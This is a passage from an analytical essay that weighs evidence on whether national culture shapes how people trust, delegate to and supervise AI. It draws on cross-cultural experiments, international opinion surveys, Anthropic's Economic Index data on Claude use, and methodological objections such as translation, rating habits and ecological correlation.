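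The Chinese participants were younger than the European Americans (average age 32 versus 40), and more of them were men (70% versus 46%). The differences in preferences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They acknowledge that other differences between the samples might explain the results, that their measures are new, and that nobody knows whether these preferences predict how people use real products. For example, someone who likes the idea of an autonomous wildlife monitor may still want to approve every payment her company makes.

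### Later tests of the theory

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that direct cross-cultural research on preferences is still scarce and that most of the evidence concerns attitudes and trust.

The most relevant later experiment only partly supports the theory. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil perceived an AI as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. The wish for humanlike AI grew with a country's cultural distance from the United States, as one would expect if culture matters. But the second group, all rich countries, includes Japan and South Korea, which psychologists usually count as interdependent societies.

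A larger study across 48 countries, summarised in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, fits the East-West pattern better. Participants imagined having an AI as their direct superior. East Asians were mostly trusting, while Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. People in less developed countries were also less negative, so income and region probably both played a part.

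Attitudes also differ within the West. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Americans were more supportive than Germans of moderating AI output to make it more accurate, safer and less biased. This is the opposite of what the contrast between a market-driven America and a rights-driven Europe suggests. The study attributes the difference to Americans' greater contact with AI, which leads them to see more need to moderate it.

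### Surveys of trust and regulation

Opinion surveys cover far more countries, though their questions are more often about trust and worry than about control. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* draws on nationally representative samples, interviewed mostly by phone or in person. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports an online survey.

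| Survey | When and where | Attitudes to AI | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025, 47 countries | 46% willing to trust AI systems | 70% think regulation is needed |
| Pew Research Center | January to June 2025, 25 countries | Median of 34% more concerned than excited, 16% more excited | Median of 55% trust their own country to regulate AI |
| Ipsos | 2025, 30 countries | 52% excited about AI products, 53% nervous | 54% trust their government to regulate AI |

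In the Melbourne study, willingness to trust AI differed mainly between richer and poorer countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust it, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Ipsos likewise found that excitement about AI seems to correlate with a country's economic outlook.

The Pew results don't divide East from West either. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In Germany and the Netherlands it was about two thirds or more, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. The EU AI Act covers Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, so something other than the text of the law must explain the large difference in trust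 between them. General confidence in the national government is a likely cause.

Answers about trust also depend on who is in power and on the question. A few months after a Republican took office, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, including 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that comparison, against 81% in Singapore. The two US figures differ by 13 points, which is as large as many of the gaps that people attribute to culture.

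The views people express in surveys may not match how carefully they oversee AI themselves. The New Times reports that in the Melbourne study, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. The 70% who want regulation must include many of these people.

### How people in different countries delegate to Claude

Usage records show behaviour rather than opinion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the latest edition of its Economic Index in June (Anthropic, 2026). The index counts a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", and as augmented when the user works through the task with Claude.

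An earlier edition, from September 2025, compared countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means average use. Anthropic's scores were 3.73 for South Korea, 3.62 for the United States, 1.86 for Japan, 1.84 for Germany and 0.27 for India. A country with 1% more income per working-age person used Claude about 0.7% more, and income statistically accounted for 71% of the variation among the countries with enough data.

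People in countries that use Claude less tend to delegate whole tasks to it more often. The kind of work could explain part of this. More than half of Indian use is coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and people may hand over code more readily than a difficult letter. But the pattern remained after Anthropic adjusted for each country's mix of tasks, and the June edition repeats that lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways even after this adjustment.

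The theory of independent and interdependent selves doesn't predict this, because it contrasts European Americans with East Asians, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore are all rich countries with above-average use. The simplest version of the stage explanation, in which newcomers supervise closely and relax later, also fits poorly, because the countries with the fewest users per head delegated the most. Anthropic cites International Monetary Fund research suggesting that workers in poorer countries may have less access to the skills and infrastructure that let AI assist them rather than replace part of their work. Limits on free accounts might also encourage people to ask for everything in one message.

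These figures have serious gaps. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index can't be used to test the finding about Chinese respondents. The country charts also leave out places with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample. And people can delegate a task in this sense while still overseeing it. Someone who tells Claude to translate a contract and then reads every line before signing has automated the translation but kept the final approval.

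The product people use strongly affects how much they delegate. The June edition rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks, scores 0.37 points higher than the chat and office products. About two thirds of this gap arises because people delegate the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. Producing a blog post, for example, typically takes 13 rounds of conversation in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. When both products ran the same Sonnet model, a gap of 0.26 points remained. So people seem to delegate more partly because of the software they use, and a country where Claude Code is popular could look culturally relaxed about AI. The data Anthropic released in January 2026 include a measure of autonomy, but the country figures cover only Claude.ai, so they can't show whether people in different countries use Claude Code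 differently.

### Does Japan welcome robots?

The most familiar claim about culture and machines is that Japan welcomes robots and the West fears them. People who make this claim usually point to Japanese animism and Buddhism, in which objects can have souls, and contrast the friendly robots of Japanese fiction with the Terminator of American films.

The best recent evidence for a difference comes from two games with real money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier American study. Each played once, with either a person or an AI agent. In one game, the first player can either end the game immediately, with 30 points for each player, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the other, both players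 decide at the same time, and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates.

American participants cooperated less with the AI agent than with a human, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either. This result is more convincing than an attitude survey because participants gained by exploiting the machine. Karpus and colleagues had also predicted that Japanese participants would exploit machines to some extent, and the data went against that prediction.

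Other studies support the claim in particular settings. According to *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan*, earlier research found that Americans become less comfortable as robots look more human, while Japanese people do not. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites researchers who found that Japanese respondents were more positive about robots caring for old people than respondents in Ireland and Finland. Those researchers suggested that Japan's greater familiarity with robots, a care policy that promotes them, and culture could explain the difference, but they did not say how culture would affect attitudes.

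The evidence that Japanese people don't generally welcome robots and AI is at least as good as the evidence that they do. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and South Korea encounter robots more but view them less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France, possibly because they have more realistic expectations. *Human–Robot Intimacy* mentions one study in which Japanese people felt less safe around robots than French people did, and another in which they were no more comfortable than Americans. *GAAIS-J*, which adapts a questionnaire on AI attitudes for Japan, notes that later research found more similarity across cultures than scholars had assumed.

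These results are compatible if being considerate to a machine differs from liking or trusting it. Someone may be polite to a robot but still feel uneasy near it and insist on approving what it does. In the games, Japanese participants did not take advantage of an AI that represented interests other than their own. Karpus and colleagues state that they did not study people using AI as a tool for their own goals, as people usually do with an AI agent at work.

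### Variation within countries, income and experience

The first objection to the claim of a cultural divide is that attitudes to AI and uses of it vary widely within countries. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the share who preferred an AI with autonomy differed by 20 percentage points between two groups of Americans, and the gap between African Americans and Chinese respondents was only somewhat larger, at 28 points. Pew found that 46% of adults under 35 in Israel were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 or over. Among the Claude users Anthropic surveyed, the share of sessions that were automated was about 7 percentage points lower for women than for men, after adjusting for occupation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites research finding that gender, age and education are strongly associated with attitudes to AI, while national culture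 plays a secondary role.

Rules also vary within countries, as the robotaxi limits in Shanghai and Jiangmen show, and American developers disagree about how much people should hand over to AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* interviewed Claude users from 159 countries and found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same people rather than dividing them into camps.

Overlapping groups can still have different averages, and a small difference can decide a vote or a product's default setting. Defenders of the cultural explanation can fairly point this out, but it leaves culture as one influence among several and doesn't justify claims about what "the Chinese" or "Europeans" want.

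A second objection is that income and experience with AI explain the national differences. Results in both the Melbourne survey and the Claude records differ between rich and poor countries, and the study comparing Germans with Americans attributes their differences to exposure to AI. But income can't explain everything, because South Korea and the United States are both rich and both use Claude heavily, yet Americans are much more worried about AI. Culture could be part of the reason, and so could the economy, the news media or the local reputation of technology companies.

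### Translation, rating habits and online panels

Surveys can also show differences that don't exist. The Chinese word for "control" may not have the same associations as the English one, so respondents in the two languages may be answering different questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* gives an example from a project on AI in education, in which Nigerians thought of the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants thought of personalisation. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing whether a questionnaire works the same way in each language, as GAAIS-J begins to do for Japanese.

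People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint more often than North American students, and that US students chose the ends more often than the others. Such habits could produce part of the difference over control in the Ge study, because the Chinese average is closer to the middle of the scale than the European American one.

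The objection can't explain the rest of that study. On connection, the Chinese average was the one further from the middle, and the nine paired choices had no middle option. All nine pointed in the same direction, which a single bad translation would not cause. The objection therefore mainly weakens the result about control, which was already the weakest.

Online samples are another source of error, because people who join survey panels differ from the general population, and the differences may vary by country. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* recruited its Eastern and Western participants on separate platforms, and their average ages were 26 and 39. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also used one platform for China and another for the United States, Germany and Australia. In the Ge study, 34% of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks or dropped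 out of the analysis, compared with 11% of the European Americans, though the results were the same when everyone was included.

Researchers usually adjust for age and income, but they can't adjust for a difference they haven't measured, such as an unusual enthusiasm for technology among young people in Beijing who fill in surveys. Pew's samples largely avoid this weakness and still show wide differences between countries. However, Pew did not survey people in China, so the comparison people argue about most relies on weaker samples.

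### From averages to individuals and governments

A relationship between national averages may not hold among individuals. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Immigrants to the United States were more likely to be illiterate than other residents, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle in states where most people could read.

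*Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* also describes a representative survey of Jews in Israel. In that survey, people with a strongly collective orientation were more likely to have negative attitudes to robots helping the old, perhaps because they think that relatives should do it. If Japan is an interdependent society and welcomes care robots, one might have expected the opposite.

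The Ge study has this problem in a less obvious form. Its pilot measured how people see themselves in relation to their surroundings, and its main study asked different people about AI. The study therefore shows that the Chinese group differed on both, but not that Chinese respondents with a more interdependent view of themselves wanted less control over AI. The African American results give the theory some support, since they fell between those of the other two groups on most measures, as it predicts. Asking the same people both sets of questions would settle the matter at little expense.

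Public opinion may be a poor guide to the law, even when it is measured accurately. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI of the 25 publics Pew surveyed, yet their country has a binding AI law that includes human supervision duties. Americans were among the most concerned, but their federal government has been removing rules. Governments also copy laws from one another, and can do so without sharing the values behind them. People in China placed a relatively high value on connection with AI in the Ge study, but the authorities there restricted companion services because of emotional dependency.

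The best answer to this objection is that people can worry about AI without wanting legislation. An American who worries about AI but distrusts the federal government may prefer to rely on courts or her own judgement, and that preference might itself be cultural. This would help explain why the level of worry in the United States doesn't match the level of regulation. It also makes the cultural explanation harder to refute, because both strict and lax laws could then be attributed to national values.

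Timing also weakens the cultural explanation. Colorado replaced its broad AI law after about two years, too soon for deep values to have changed. Attitudes to AI can change that quickly, however. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed representative samples in Switzerland, before and after the launch of ChatGPT, on how much control people should keep in various decisions, from a human deciding alone to a fully autonomous AI. Acceptance of AI fell, and support for decisions by humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. If opinions move this much within a few years, a single survey is weak evidence of lasting national values.

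Colorado and Britain kept a right to human review when they loosened their laws, so defenders of the cultural divide claim can argue that culture limits how much the rules change, though not when they change. But Brazil went without this right, and nobody has shown that Brazilians value human review less.

### How misunderstanding exaggerates the divide

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that observers overestimate how far East and West disagree. They think mistrust between the regions owes more to misunderstanding, and less to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. One of their examples is China's social credit system, which many Western accounts have described inaccurately. They add that countries can cooperate on practical questions without agreeing on underlying principles, since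 two governments may support the same safety test for different reasons.

Coverage of China's 2026 policy on AI agents shows how such errors arise. Trade articles that mistook the policy for binding law would have led readers to think the state was imposing strict control on agents, when the document mostly promotes them. Few people outside China will check the original, so people can go on citing a mistake like this for years as evidence of national character.

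Even if the argument is right, some differences are more than misunderstandings. China requires an agent's behaviour to conform to "mainstream societal values". The EU's oversight rules have no such requirement, and a better translation won't remove that difference. But the requirement reflects what the Chinese government wants, which may not be what the Chinese public would choose.

### Where culture could still matter

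Culture looks more promising as an explanation of how people relate to AI than of how they supervise it. The Ge study found much larger differences in connection and feelings than in control. Stanford HAI reports that 52% of respondents worldwide were at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship, compared with 42% in the United States. A company would have good reason to test different versions of its assistant in different countries when deciding whether it should chat, remember birthdays or stay in the background.

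Cultural differences could also affect how people treat machines that work for someone else, and how companies design those machines. Karpus and colleagues give the example of two vehicles approaching a gap beside a broken-down lorry, where each driver can slow down or push through. If American drivers feel no guilt about forcing a driverless car to brake, robotaxis may travel more slowly in American cities than in Japanese ones, or their makers may program them to be more assertive in the United States.

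Researchers could look for cultural differences in how people use agents at work by studying the settings that law and contracts leave open. If a company sold the same invoice agent, at the same price and with the same starting limit of €500, to similar firms in several countries, the theory of independent and interdependent selves predicts that clerks in more interdependent societies would raise the limit sooner or turn off the approval screen more often. If clerks with equal experience still differed, and the difference correlated with their views of themselves as well as their nationality, that would be much stronger evidence for culture than anything now available.
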